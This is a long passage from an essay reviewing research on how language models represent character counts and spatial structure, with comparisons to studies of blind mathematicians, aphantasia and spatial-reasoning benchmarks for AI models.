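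Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's hidden states for each count from 1 to 150 and found that these representations of position lay along a twisting curve, somewhat like a helix. The curve is one-dimensional because the count alone fixes a point on it, but it bends through several dimensions, and six directions captured 95% of the variation among the averages. A linear probe after the second layer still predicted the count almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. That result alone would suggest that the model represents position along a straight line.

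Bending the line lets the model keep all 150 positions at a similar distance from the centre while separating each one from its neighbours. On a straight line, they would have to be either very close together or spread over a very wide range.

A curve also lets the model compare two counts. An attention head computes how strongly to attend to an earlier token by multiplying two lists of numbers, one from each token, entry by entry and adding up the results. The total is large when the lists point in the same direction. At the line break, the model stores the width of the previous line on a similar curve, and certain heads rotate the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width.

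A circle with two degrees per character shows how this works, although Claude's curve is more complicated. A line width of 50 is at 100 degrees and a character count of 42 is at 84. A head that adds 16 degrees turns the count to 100, the same angle as the width, so the head attends strongly to the line break. At a count of 10, the head turns the angle from 20 degrees to 36. That is 64 degrees from the width, so the match, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, falls from 1 to 0.44. The same rotation works for any width. If the model stored both numbers on a straight line, their product would keep growing with the count and would not peak near the edge.

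Gurnee and colleagues call these boundary heads. A single head is not enough, because the one they examined most closely responds almost the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Claude uses several heads with different offsets. One head's output changes most when 10 to 20 characters remain and another's when 5 to 15 remain, so the sum of the heads' outputs can distinguish every distance that matters.

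Finally, the model compares the space left with the length of the word it is about to write. Late in the network, it represents these two lengths in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the combinations where the word fits from those where it does not. Gurnee and colleagues tested such a boundary on real text. Given one place that needed a line break and one that did not, it ranked them correctly about 91% of the time. Some errors arise because the model does not always predict the right word.

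The study doesn't explain some steps, including how Claude determines the line width when earlier lines differ in length and how it handles words of several tokens. Gurnee and colleagues say their early probing and patching made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. For instance, they had not expected the model to store the line width only at the line breaks.

### Changing the count and fooling it

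Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the curve by removing the directions that contain it from an early layer. Claude's predictions got much worse where a line break came next and barely changed elsewhere. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions.

The researchers then changed the count in the "aluminum" example without altering the text, by subtracting the average hidden state for a count of 42 and adding the average for another count. Changing only the six directions of the curve changed whether the model predicted a line break. A similar edit to the directions for the remaining space also changed the prediction. As in the patching experiments with months, these targeted edits are stronger evidence than damage alone.

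The researchers also built what they call a visual illusion. The heads that count characters normally attend to the previous line break. But in the output of programs that compare versions of a file, "@@" marks a place where the count should start, and some of these heads attend to it instead. When the researchers put "@@" into the "aluminum" example without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it, which disrupted the prediction of a line break.

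The researchers tried 180 pairs of characters in the same place. Most moderately lowered the probability of a line break, which usually remained the most likely prediction. A few had a much larger effect, and most of these also occur in code, such as ">>" and "}}". Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more. The illusion also worked when they asked Claude directly which of two lines was shorter.

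People make comparable mistakes. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of a line change how long it looks, possibly because people apply habits from judging depth. Claude's mistake seems to come from applying a habit learned from code to ordinary prose. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the two mistakes have the same cause, but Claude's mistake is good evidence for their account, because they predicted that specific error from the mechanism.

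### Open models and the moment the curve appears

Gurnee and colleagues studied a model that outsiders cannot inspect. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same structure in open models, using 1,000 documents with lines of up to 150 characters.

| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | Best linear probe for the count (R²) | Layer with the best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
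| GPT-2 family | 12–20% | 0.36 (GPT-2) | 6 |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 | 11 |

The largest GPT-2 did far worse than the smaller Pythia-410m, so size does not explain the differences. T-Tech suggests that the models' training data contained different amounts of text with fixed line widths. The open models' clearest representation of the count also came in later layers than Claude's. In most of the open models, three directions captured nearly all the variation between counts.

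T-Tech found that the curve turned once about every 155 characters in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. This is close to the line width of 150, so the period may depend on the range of counts in the experiment. Tests with other widths could show whether the period is fixed.

T-Tech's probes cannot show whether the models use the count, but Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. Removing the three main directions of the curve sharply increased the model's errors, while removing three random directions had little effect. They then trained the model to move its hidden states towards a perfect helix, without giving it the correct line breaks. Its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the correct line breaks.

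The tidier helix accounted for only part of the improvement. When Todd and colleagues copied the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters. The training must therefore have changed something outside the three directions it targeted. Copying a different small set of directions, or copying from later layers, recovered much of the gain. The helix is thus a necessary part of Llama's method, but the later layers also need information from other parts of the hidden state.

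In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari followed the curve as it formed in a small model trained on synthetic text with a single line width. The curve appeared fairly suddenly, as the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Early in training, removing the directions in which the curve would later form had no effect, but removing them did more and more damage as the curve took shape. The curve and its use developed together in this model, whereas Xun found that readable information in Pythia usually seemed to go unused. Chaudhari's model had only one task to learn, which may explain why the two developed so closely together.

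### How far the likeness to place cells goes

Gurnee and colleagues also describe the curve in terms of ten features, each active over a limited range of counts. One responds to counts of about 35 to 55 and another to about 45 to 65. They compare these features to the place cells of an animal on a straight track, where each cell responds to one stretch and neighbouring stretches overlap. They compare the features for the remaining space to boundary cells, because each responds at a certain distance from the edge. The features for larger counts cover wider ranges, much as people and animals perceive larger numbers less precisely.

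Place cells and count features are less alike in other respects. A place cell is a neuron, but a count feature is a direction that a training procedure extracts from the hidden states, and the same representation can equally be described as a single curve. The ten ranges are not arbitrary, however, because Gurnee and colleagues found similar features when they repeated the extraction at different sizes. Place cells can switch to unrelated locations when an animal enters a new room, whereas the count features mostly keep their meaning from one text to the next, though some respond mainly on long lines or close to the edge.

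A rat updates its position from its own movements and from landmarks, whereas Claude works out its character count separately for every token, from the lengths of the tokens since the last line break, and can do this for all the tokens of a document at once. The count also has no equivalent of the repeating lattice of grid cells. The circles that models use for numbers come closer, because they combine several cycles of different lengths.

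The features that do match may arise in any system, brain or language model, that has to fit an ordered quantity into a few dimensions and still tell neighbouring values apart. Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve much like Claude's, although the simulation contained no text and nothing that moved through a space. Similar curves appear in models' representations of colours, dates, years, and the rows and columns of tables.

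Efficient storage doesn't fully explain how Claude represents the count. A rotation can slide Claude's rippled curve along itself, which lets its boundary heads line up 42 with 50 and 92 with 100 in the same way. Most rippled curves, including those in the simulation, don't have this property. A curve built from regular waves does, so the need to calculate with the count, as well as to store it, may have shaped Claude's curve. The simulation also doesn't produce the widening ranges. These may arise because errors build up along a line as the model adds more token lengths, or because training text contains fewer long lines. Similar pressures could act on animals.

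A triangular lattice would be a more distinctive sign of a brain-like map than overlapping ranges, but it might also arise outside brains. In 2018, Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to track its position in a simulated arena from its speed and direction, and some of its units developed lattices like those of grid cells. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2022 that such lattices depended on particular choices in the training setup. Language models have little reason to track movement across a floor, but they do have to follow text laid out in two dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude has separate features for the rows and columns of a table. Researchers could test whether the model combines them into a lattice or represents the row and column separately, like someone tracking a bird's neck and legs as two separate numbers.

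## Mathematics without sight or mental images

Researchers cannot remove part of a person's thinking as they remove directions from a model's hidden states, but they can study people who lack a support that most others have. Blind people cannot look at a diagram or a number line. People with aphantasia can see normally but cannot deliberately form mental images. If mathematics requires sight or mental images, both groups should struggle with it.

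Amalric, Denghien and Dehaene (2018), in *On the role of visual experience in mathematical development*, give reasons to think that mathematics depends on visual experience and reasons to doubt it. Albert Einstein told the mathematician Jacques Hadamard that the elements of his thought were signs and images "of visual and muscular type". But Nicholas Saunderson, who lost his sight in his first year, became a professor of mathematics at Cambridge and lectured on light and colours. Bernard Morin, also blind, was the first to construct a sphere eversion, a way of turning a sphere inside out.

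### Blind mathematicians in the scanner

Amalric and colleagues built on an earlier study of sighted people. Amalric and Dehaene (2016), in *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 equally educated people from other fields. The participants heard mathematical statements, such as "A finite left-invariant measure over a compact group is bi-invariant", and general-knowledge statements. They thought about each one for four seconds, then pressed a button for true, false or meaningless. The mathematicians got 63% of the mathematical statements and 65% of the general-knowledge statements right. The comparison group got 64% of the general-knowledge statements right but only 37% of the mathematical ones, where guessing would give 33%.

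Algebra, analysis, topology and geometry all activated largely the same areas in the mathematicians' brains. These included parts of the frontal lobes, the lower side of the temporal lobes, and the intraparietal sulcus, a groove towards the top of the brain that responds to quantities. Even easy mathematical statements activated these areas more than hard general-knowledge statements did, so difficulty does not explain the pattern. Areas that handle language and general knowledge were barely active.

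Some of these areas are close to the visual system, and one was more active for statements that the mathematicians found easier to visualise, so the network might grow out of visual experience. To test this, Amalric and colleagues gave the same task to three blind men, labelled A, B and C. A teaches arithmetic and geometry at a leading French university, and B is known for a breakthrough in geometry. C has a doctorate on lambda calculus, a formal system for describing computation, and works as a research engineer. The three men also judged simpler statements, such as the claim that an equilateral triangle can be divided into two right triangles.

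| Person | Loss of sight | Advanced mathematics | General knowledge | Simple geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Between ages 3 and 10 | 67% | 63% | 100% |
| B | At 11 | 79% | 73% | 88% |
| C | Blind from birth | 44% | 64% | 83% |
| Sighted mathematicians (average) | None | 63% | 65% | 80% |

The blind men used the same network as the sighted mathematicians. C was a partial exception. He showed little activity during the advanced statements, but he had less mathematical training than the others and found these statements hard. His activity during the simpler statements closely matched theirs.

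This is good evidence that the network can develop without sight, but it rests on very few people. A and B could see as young children, when they learned to count and recognise shapes, so only C's case tests whether someone can manage with no visual experience. The statistical tests found no reliable difference in accuracy between the blind and sighted groups, but with only three blind participants, they could have missed anything except a large difference. The evidence is stronger for simple arithmetic. In *Absence of visual experience modifies the neural basis of numerical thinking* (2016), Kanjlia, Lane and colleagues scanned 17 people blind from birth and 19 blindfolded sighted people as they solved equations such as 27 − 12 = x. The two groups did about equally well and used similar brain areas.

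In both studies, the blind participants also used part of the occipital cortex, at the back of the brain, which mainly processes vision in sighted people. They may have been forming mental images. A, who had the most extensive occipital activity, rated the advanced statements as the easiest to picture, while C reported no imagery for them. Yet the sighted mathematicians, who also reported plenty of imagery, showed no such activity. The area may instead have adapted its usual processing of shapes to mathematics, or taken on a new function. Amalric and colleagues say that three people are too few to decide between these explanations.

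They conclude that advanced mathematics builds on abstract systems for number and space that are not tied to any particular sense. Supporters of grounded cognition could accept the scans but reject the conclusion, because the parietal lobe also helps direct the eyes, guide the hands and rotate imagined objects. If the network uses space, it probably uses more than a fixed left-to-right line, since professional mathematicians show little sign of the SNARC effect.

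### Hearing a V as five

In sighted people, a patch on the lower right side of the brain responds more strongly to written digits than to letters. In *A number-form area in the blind*, Abboud, Maidenbaum and colleagues (2015) tested whether the patch learns this from the look of digits. They studied nine blind people using a device that turns pictures into music. The device conveys shape through time and pitch, and colour through different instruments.

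After 25 to 30 hours of training, the participants heard the shapes I, V and X in the scanner. On each trial they named the letter, the colour or the Roman numeral, so the same sound could mean "V", "blue" or "five". They were right 86% to 90% of the time on all three tasks. The patch was more active when they treated the shapes as numbers, and it was close to where earlier researchers had found it in sighted people. Since the sounds were identical, the difference in activity must have come from the task.

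Abboud and colleagues propose that the patch develops its role through its connections. When people rest, activity in connected brain areas tends to rise and fall together. Activity in the number patch rose and fell with activity in an area that handles quantities, while activity in a letter patch on the left side of the brain followed the language areas. This held for both blind and sighted people. Blind mathematicians also used this part of the brain for spoken statements that contained no written symbols, so it seems to do more than recognise digits. However, the device gave its users shapes, so the experiment replaced sight with hearing but kept the spatial pattern.

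### Blind children and their fingers

Blind adults have had years to make up for their lack of sight, so blind children are a better test of whether blindness slows learning. Crollen, Warusfel and colleagues (2021), in *Early visual deprivation does not prevent the emergence of basic numerical abilities*, tested 12 blind and 16 sighted children aged 6 to 13. The blind children got 88% of spoken additions and subtractions right and took 5 seconds on average, compared with 62% and 11.5 seconds for the sighted children.

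This probably overstates the blind children's advantage. The sighted children wore blindfolds, which was unfamiliar to them, and the blind children scored somewhat higher on a test of verbal ability, although that difference was not statistically significant. The blind children also did better on every test of verbal memory, which would help with sums they could only hear. However, *Early visual deprivation disrupts the mental representation of numbers* reports that losing sight early affects how visually impaired children represent numbers.

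The most informative difference was in how the children counted. In one task, they heard a mixed series of two syllables, "pa" and "ji", and had to say how many there were of each. All the sighted children used their fingers, compared with five of the 11 blind children who took part. The blind children scored 6.6 out of 10 and the sighted children 7.9, but the difference was not statistically significant.

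An earlier experiment shows how fingers help with counting. In *The role of vision in the development of finger-number interactions*, Crollen, Mahe and colleagues (2011) gave 14 blind and 14 sighted children five counting tasks. The blind children used their fingers much less than the sighted children but did as well on three of the tasks, such as counting how often a word came up in a story. They did worse on the two-syllable task and tended to do worse when counting taps on the shoulder while saying "bla bla bla", and both tasks make it hard to keep a count in words. On the shoulder-tap task, the three blind children who used their fingers averaged 9.7 out of 10, and the other blind children averaged 6.9.

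So fingers are a useful support, but children can often use verbal memory instead, unless something else is occupying it. This fits the milder version of the acquisition claim, as does the training study in which kindergarteners who learned finger counting got better at adding. The comparison with the three finger-counters is weak evidence by itself, since they may have been better at counting.

Children also seem to learn the customary way to use their fingers through sight. When the researchers asked all the children to count on their fingers, every sighted child raised them in the usual order. Only six of the blind children raised their fingers, and others drummed them on the table or pinched the tips. To show six, two of the blind children held up three fingers on each hand instead of a full hand and a thumb. They used their bodies to count as much as the sighted children did, but they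 didn't divide numbers into fives.

### A different map of the clock

Blind people also seem to organise space differently. *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting* (Chen and Monroy, 2026) reviews evidence that blind people keep track of a room as well as sighted people do but often find a shopping centre or a city harder. Sighted people tend to remember where things are relative to one another, while blind people more often remember places relative to themselves, in the order they encountered them.

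In *Altered grid-like coding in early blind people* (2024), Sigismondi, Xu and colleagues looked for the six-peaked signal that researchers use as a sign of grid cells. They scanned 19 people who had lost their sight before age five and 19 blindfolded sighted people. Participants imagined walking in a straight line from one number on a clock face to another, then said whether a third number would be on their left or right. Blind participants answered correctly 92% of the time and sighted participants 95%.

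The sighted group had the six-peaked signal in the left entorhinal cortex but not the right. The blind group did not have it on either side. Their signal peaked four times instead, which could mean that their map repeats in squares rather than triangles, or that they tracked their position along two perpendicular axes. *Spatial Language Processing in the Blind* (Struiksma, Noordzij and colleagues, 2011) cites a study in which blind people solved a spatial task with X and Y coordinates, while sighted people used visual images.

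The contrast between the groups is uncertain because the strength of the six-peaked signal did not differ significantly between them, partly because it varied so much among the blind participants. A separate analysis did find that the blind group's data were about four times as likely if the group had no such signal as if it had one. If the four-peaked pattern is real, people can answer spatial questions almost equally well with differently shaped maps, so the triangular lattice is not required for spatial reasoning, let alone for abstract reasoning.

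### People who cannot picture things

*Living and learning with a blind mind's eye* (Cavazos, 2025) reports that aphantasia affects roughly 2% to 5% of people. Brailey Sims, a research mathematician who describes himself as a geometer, has it. In *Aphantasia and Mathematical Thinking* (2018), he compares his imagination to a completely dark room, described to him so well that he could reach out and touch everything in it. After looking at a page of his own work, he knows what was in the diagram and can imagine the effects of changing it, but he sees nothing. He thinks the absence of visual detail helps him work abstractly. He has more trouble with long algebraic calculations, for which he needs pen and paper.

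Larger studies also find that people with aphantasia do well on spatial tasks. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* reports that they are at least as accurate as other people at mental rotation, which involves judging whether two drawings show the same object from different angles. They usually take longer, and one patient reported using a sense of space and movement instead of an image. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* describes an experiment by Jianghao Liu and Paolo Bartolomeo in which people compared things from memory, such as the lengths of a beaver and a fox. Those with aphantasia were as accurate as the others but slower on every kind of question except spatial ones.

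There is less evidence about mathematics. *Hippocampal-occipital connectivity reflects autobiographical memory deficits in aphantasia* describes a study of 30 people that used mental arithmetic as a comparison task. People with aphantasia described 20% of the personal memories they retrieved as vivid, compared with 86% for the others. The groups did not differ reliably in how hard they found the arithmetic problems or how fast they responded. This suggests that ordinary arithmetic does not require mental images, but it is weak evidence about harder mathematics.

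Mental images can even slow reasoning. If the cat is dirtier than the dog and the dog is dirtier than the horse, then the cat is dirtier than the horse. People tend to take longer to solve problems like this when the words call up pictures, perhaps because they spend time imagining irrelevant details such as mud. Le Clézio, Delem and colleagues (2026), in *Is Aphantasia Characterized By a Different Cognitive Style That Shapes Reasoning?*, found this delay in people with typical imagery and a smaller one in people with aphantasia. The delay is evidence against the idea that people solve these problems by using pictures, because then problems that are easy to picture should be easier to solve.

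The philosophers Uku Tooming and Roomet Jakapi see aphantasia as a challenge to David Hume's view that people think about triangles in general by picturing a particular one. As *Aphantasia and abstract thoughts* (Research in Estonia, 2026) summarises their argument, people with aphantasia should struggle with abstract thought if it needs images, but they don't.

A defender of Hume could reply that people with aphantasia have images but are not aware of them. Takamura, Coustaty and colleagues found that the eyes of people with aphantasia tend to move towards imagined targets, as other people's do. This might mean that they have hidden images, or that they use another method that produces the same eye movements. The argument therefore counts against the view that people need images they can consciously call up. It doesn't rule out unconscious images, and it is only weak evidence against the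 claim that abstract thought uses space, because people with aphantasia seem to keep their spatial ability.

### Replacing a support and having none

Sight cannot be necessary for arithmetic, since people blind from birth do it well, and C's case suggests that the same is true of more advanced mathematics. This refutes the strict acquisition claim for vision. But everyone in these studies had other ways of learning about number and space. Blind people count steps, handle objects and find their way around buildings. Repeating a movement changes how many items people then seem to see nearby, and Togoli, Crollen and colleagues (2020) conclude in *The shared numerical representation for action and perception develops independently from vision* that this link between action and number does not depend on visual experience. The studies show that people can replace one support with another, but not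 whether anyone could manage with none. Chalmers thinks a human born with no working senses would probably never develop thought.

A model trained only on text is closer to that case than any blind person is. It also learns words such as "left" and "above" only from other words. Struiksma and colleagues had 13 blind and 13 sighted people judge whether two spoken sentences described the same arrangement, such as one person standing to the left of another. Both groups used the same area of the left parietal lobe, so understanding spatial language does not require sight. But blind people still have the bodily experience of turning left, which a text-only model lacks.

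Saunderson's lectures on colour are a better parallel. He could not have learned about light by seeing it, so he must have relied on what sighted people had worked out and described. Optics is largely about angles and distances, which language conveys well. This supports the inheritance claim, although Saunderson could also learn the shape of a lens by touch.

These cases help in interpreting a model whose mechanism differs from the usual human one. Blind children who keep a count in words reach the same answers as sighted children who use their fingers, and researchers could tell the two methods apart by giving the children something else to say. An unusual method therefore need not mean poor reasoning, but it can fail under different conditions. The image-trained Chameleon struggled to follow routes without its image direction. Like the sighted children with their fingers, it may have come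 to rely on a support that was available while it was learning.

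## Problems that people solve by picturing

If models are held back by lacking spatial and bodily supports, the effects should be clearest on problems that people solve by forming a picture. In a standard example from 1989, the psychologists Ronald Finke, Steven Pinker and Martha Farah gave people instructions like these: imagine a capital D, turn it 90 degrees to the left, then attach a capital J to the bottom, in the centre. The result looks like an umbrella, which the instructions never mention, so many psychologists concluded that people find the answer by inspecting a mental image.

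McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, gave language models the same kind of problem. They took 12 items from the 1989 study and wrote 48 new ones. In one of these, two lower-case o's sit side by side, a third o rests on top, and a v touches the bottom in the centre. People could reasonably call this balloons, a bunch of flowers or an ice cream. A hundred adults each listened to 15 of the 60 items and had to answer without drawing. The models received all 60 as text. Another 376 people rated how well each answer described a drawing of the intended shape, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). McCarty and Morales also rated the answers, and their ratings counted for half the score.

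| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5, with the most reasoning | 3.35 |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o3, drawing an image at each step | 2.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 |
| GPT-5, with the least reasoning | 2.04 |
| Qwen 3 VL (open, trained with images) | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3 (open, text only) | 1.58 |

Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and o3-Pro scored significantly higher than people. o3 also scored higher, but its lead was not significant after the study corrected for multiple comparisons.

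### Whether words are enough

The umbrella problem is easy to solve in words. A capital D has a straight side on the left and a curve on the right. A quarter turn to the left puts the curve on top and the straight side at the bottom, making a dome. A J is a stem with a hook at its lower end, so the dome on top of the J looks like an umbrella.

McCarty and Morales think the models probably did something like this. They point out that a model given only text does not use the part of its network that processes images. Longer written reasoning improved the scores, while drawing an image at each step lowered o3's score and helped none of the models they tested. They also cite people with aphantasia, who often say they use words to solve such problems. The one participant who reported no mental imagery had the fifth-highest score of the hundred.

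This argument has two weak points. Longer reasoning helps with most hard problems, so its benefit here is little evidence about the format of the model's thinking. And the models that outscored people had all been trained on both images and text. The best test of a purely verbal route would be a model trained only on text, as three of the four open models in the study were (Qwen 3, DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-120b). All three scored below people, but they were also weaker models in general, so their scores don't show that a model needs images.

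The comparison with people is also uneven, because the models could write down intermediate results while people had to hold everything in their heads. A fairer test would let people make notes in words but not draw. McCarty and Morales also suggest that imagining what objects look like may be separate from imagining where their parts are. If so, a model could solve these problems with a representation of positions, learned from text, that is neither a sentence nor a picture.

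### Turning things round in words

Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler found in 1971 that people take longer to solve mental rotation problems the further they have to turn the object, as if they were rotating it gradually. Researchers can describe a rotation in words to test a model's reasoning without requiring it to interpret an image.

*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (April 2026) uses problems about changes of viewpoint. The problems had two to five steps, and people solved all of them.

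| Model | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (text only) | 58% | 41% | 36% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (trained with images) | 53% | 49% | 48% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (text only) | 89% | 74% | 68% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B (trained with images) | 68% | 62% | 56% | 54% |
| Qwen3-32B, answering directly | 50% | 52% | 54% | 56% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning first | 81% | 64% | 49% | 39% |

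Qwen2.5-32B solved 89% of two-step problems and 62% of five-step problems. If its chance of going wrong at each step were fixed, it would have solved about 74% of the five-step problems. Longer problems therefore seem to make each step harder, perhaps because the model loses track of which way it is facing. Written reasoning helped Qwen3-32B a lot on short problems but hurt it on long ones, so it isn't a dependable replacement for whatever people use to solve these problems.

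*Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (May 2026) tested models on spatial questions in eight languages and found even lower scores. GPT-4o, answering directly, passed the rotation task 2% of the time in English, never in Spanish and 27% of the time in Korean. An ability to rotate things should not depend so much on the language of the question, so some of these failures probably come from how the models read the question or format the answer. Results on a related task, checking a rotation, are even harder to interpret. The small model SmolLM2 passed it every time in Arabic and Thai and never in English, which would happen if it always gave the same answer.

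*Spatial-IQ* (July 2026) tested newer models on scenes rotated by 90 or 180 degrees. At 90 degrees, accuracy ranged from 3.5% for a GLM model to 40.1% for a Claude model. People who could handle a scene at 90 degrees also tended to handle it at 180, with a correlation of 0.39. For most of the leading models, the correlation was only about 0.2, as if they solved each problem separately instead of using one general method for rotation. Skill at rotation was also largely unrelated to skill at counting objects in the same scenes.

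### Mazes, and a test that models have caught up on

Mazes give a clearer sign that different formats suit models and people. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (April 2026) presented the same mazes to models in two formats, a grid laid out like the maze itself and an adjacency list, which states only which cells connect to which. Most people would want the grid, because they can see the dead ends, but the models did much better with the list.

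A list turns finding a route into a series of lookups, which attention does well. With a grid, the model first has to work out which characters, which may be far apart in the text, are above and below each other. Claude 3.5 Haiku has to do something similar to work out where a line of text ends.

Performance fell steadily as the mazes grew from 5 × 5 cells to 9 × 9. Most models, though not GPT-5-mini, did badly unless the prompt told them to reason step by step. This instruction brought Claude Haiku 4.5 back up to 78%, so a model's score without it can greatly understate the model's ability.

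People no longer clearly outperform the best models at everyday spatial reasoning in text. SimpleBench has over 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and trick wording. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7%, and Claude Fable scored 81.9%. On the benchmark's website, the statement that people outperform every model tested is now crossed out. Nine people are too few to show whether a two-point difference is real, but the large gap that the benchmark was designed to measure is gone.

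Many of the low scores on rotation and mazes come from small or outdated models. These scores show that the tasks are unusually hard for models, but not how well the strongest models of December 2026 would do.

### Failing to see

When a model gets a question about a picture wrong, it may have misread the picture or reasoned badly from a correct reading. *Lost in Aggregation* (June 2026), a study of maze navigation, divides the task into taking in the surroundings, learning how the places connect, and choosing moves. People take in their surroundings through sight, hearing and touch, whereas a model receives only image and text tokens. A mistake at any of the three stages can produce the same wrong turn.

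*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, November 24, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 visual questions that people find easy. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The researchers wrote the questions in families of four close variants.

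The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the benchmark. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less on these questions than on questions about text and symbols.

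This pattern makes sense if the models fail at seeing. An image-trained model converts a picture into hidden states before reasoning about it. If the conversion loses the steam above one mug, further reasoning can't recover it. If the reasoning itself were at fault, extra reasoning should help more, as it did on the umbrella problems. The mug question also needs very little spatial reasoning, since the model only has to notice the steam and count.

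The figure of 73% depends partly on how Kelly and colleagues built the test. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they looked for mistakes that would seem absurd to people. The difference in how much extra reasoning helps is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how many visual questions the test contains.

*HumanSightBench* (2026), also from November, tries to separate seeing from other skills more directly. It contains 2,876 short questions in seven categories, from reading text in images to tracking objects. Its designers first established that people could answer the questions, then removed ambiguous ones and checked that each picture contained the evidence for the answer. Models still showed consistent weaknesses. Because these checks removed most of the opportunities to misunderstand the task, the errors probably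 reflect what the models failed to see.

Seeing and spatial reasoning can also fail independently. The text-only model Qwen2.5-32B solved most of the viewpoint problems. A model that can see may read a neon sign correctly and still fail to navigate a maze.

### Training with pictures

The viewpoint results allow a rough comparison of models trained with and without images, because Alibaba built its Qwen2.5-VL models by training the Qwen2.5 language models further with images. At the smaller size, the image-trained model did slightly worse on two-step problems but clearly better on five-step ones, and averaged 49% against the language model's 42%. At the larger size, the image-trained model did worse at every length, averaging 60% against 73%. If training on images taught a general skill for imagining a turn, it should have improved both sizes.

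Further training can also damage a model's existing skills, so the larger model's losses don't show that learning from images is harmful in itself. McCarty and Morales tested a similar pair, Qwen 3 and Qwen 3 VL. The image-trained version scored higher on the letter problems, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

Images seem to make little consistent difference to how accurately models reason about text. Ablation experiments by Zhang and colleagues, from November 2026, tested what image-trained models use when they reason, and suggest that images matter more than the accuracy results indicate. The earlier experiments on Chameleon used routes described in words. Zhang and colleagues also wrote text versions of mental rotation, paper folding and seeing a scene from someone else's position, and removed the direction that separates images from text in the models' hidden states.

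In Qwen3-VL-32B, removing the chosen directions cut accuracy from 78% to 23% on the easier rotation problems and from 61% to 15% on the harder ones. Removing random directions of the same size lowered accuracy by 7 points on average and by 18 at most. On problems that involve taking another person's perspective, removing the chosen directions lowered two models' scores by 22 to 43 points, while removing random directions changed them by no more than 4.

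This is the strongest evidence against a purely verbal route, at least for this model, because the model needed something connected with images to answer even though no image was present. This doesn't show that the model formed a picture, since the direction might carry information about position that training on images happened to store there. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B got only 32% of the easier rotation problems right to begin with, so the dependence is clearest in a model that can do the task.

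The findings of Zhang and colleagues and of McCarty and Morales are compatible, because a model could write its reasoning in words while its hidden states represent each step in a form that it partly learned from pictures. Repeating the ablation on the umbrella problems would test this. If the score fell as sharply as it did for rotation, the model would be relying on more than the words in its reasoning.

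### Drawing while reasoning

People who get stuck on a spatial problem often draw a sketch, and developers have begun to give models a similar option. The results so far are mixed. When McCarty and Morales had o3 generate an image after each instruction, its score fell. Image generators often make mistakes when combining several parts, and an error in the first drawing will affect every later step.

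*WM-VLM* (September 2026) instead uses training examples that alternate between words and pictures. The words name a rotation of a Tetris piece, and the picture shows the result. In the three-dimensional version, a picture follows every quarter turn, so the model never has to track more than one turn without a picture. In comparison, models that reasoned only in text sometimes got the answer right but needed very long chains of thought.

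A model may also use pictures without reasoning about space. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (March 2026) gave models a tool for rotating stacks of cubes, then asked which of several options could not be a rotation of the original stack. With free use of the tool, accuracy reached 97.5%. But the models did this by turning the stack until a flat view looked like one of the options, so they were comparing two-dimensional pictures.

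When the researchers allowed only small, successive turns, the models never confirmed a match by continuing to rotate the stack, although the researchers had told them in the prompt that they could reach exactly the same angle. The tool did the rotating that people do in their heads. A person with a real stack of cubes might well use the same shortcut, so the high score fairly measures what the model and tool can do together, but it is very weak evidence of what the model can do alone.

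### Proofs about shapes in four dimensions

Models that misjudge which mugs are steaming also produced some of the most important geometric results of 2026. In papers dated December 4, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. An ordinary sphere is a two-dimensional surface because it takes two coordinates to specify a position on it, while a four-dimensional sphere takes four. The conjecture was that any space that can be continuously stretched into a four-dimensional sphere can also be reshaped into one smoothly, without sharp creases. The papers construct "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

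GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) uses the function y = x³ to explain the difference between a continuous match and a smooth one. Both this function and its inverse, the cube root, are continuous. But the graph of the cube root is vertical at zero, so it has no slope there and is not smooth. A different function, y = x, does match the two lines smoothly. To show that a sphere is exotic, a proof has to rule out all of the infinitely many possible smooth matches.

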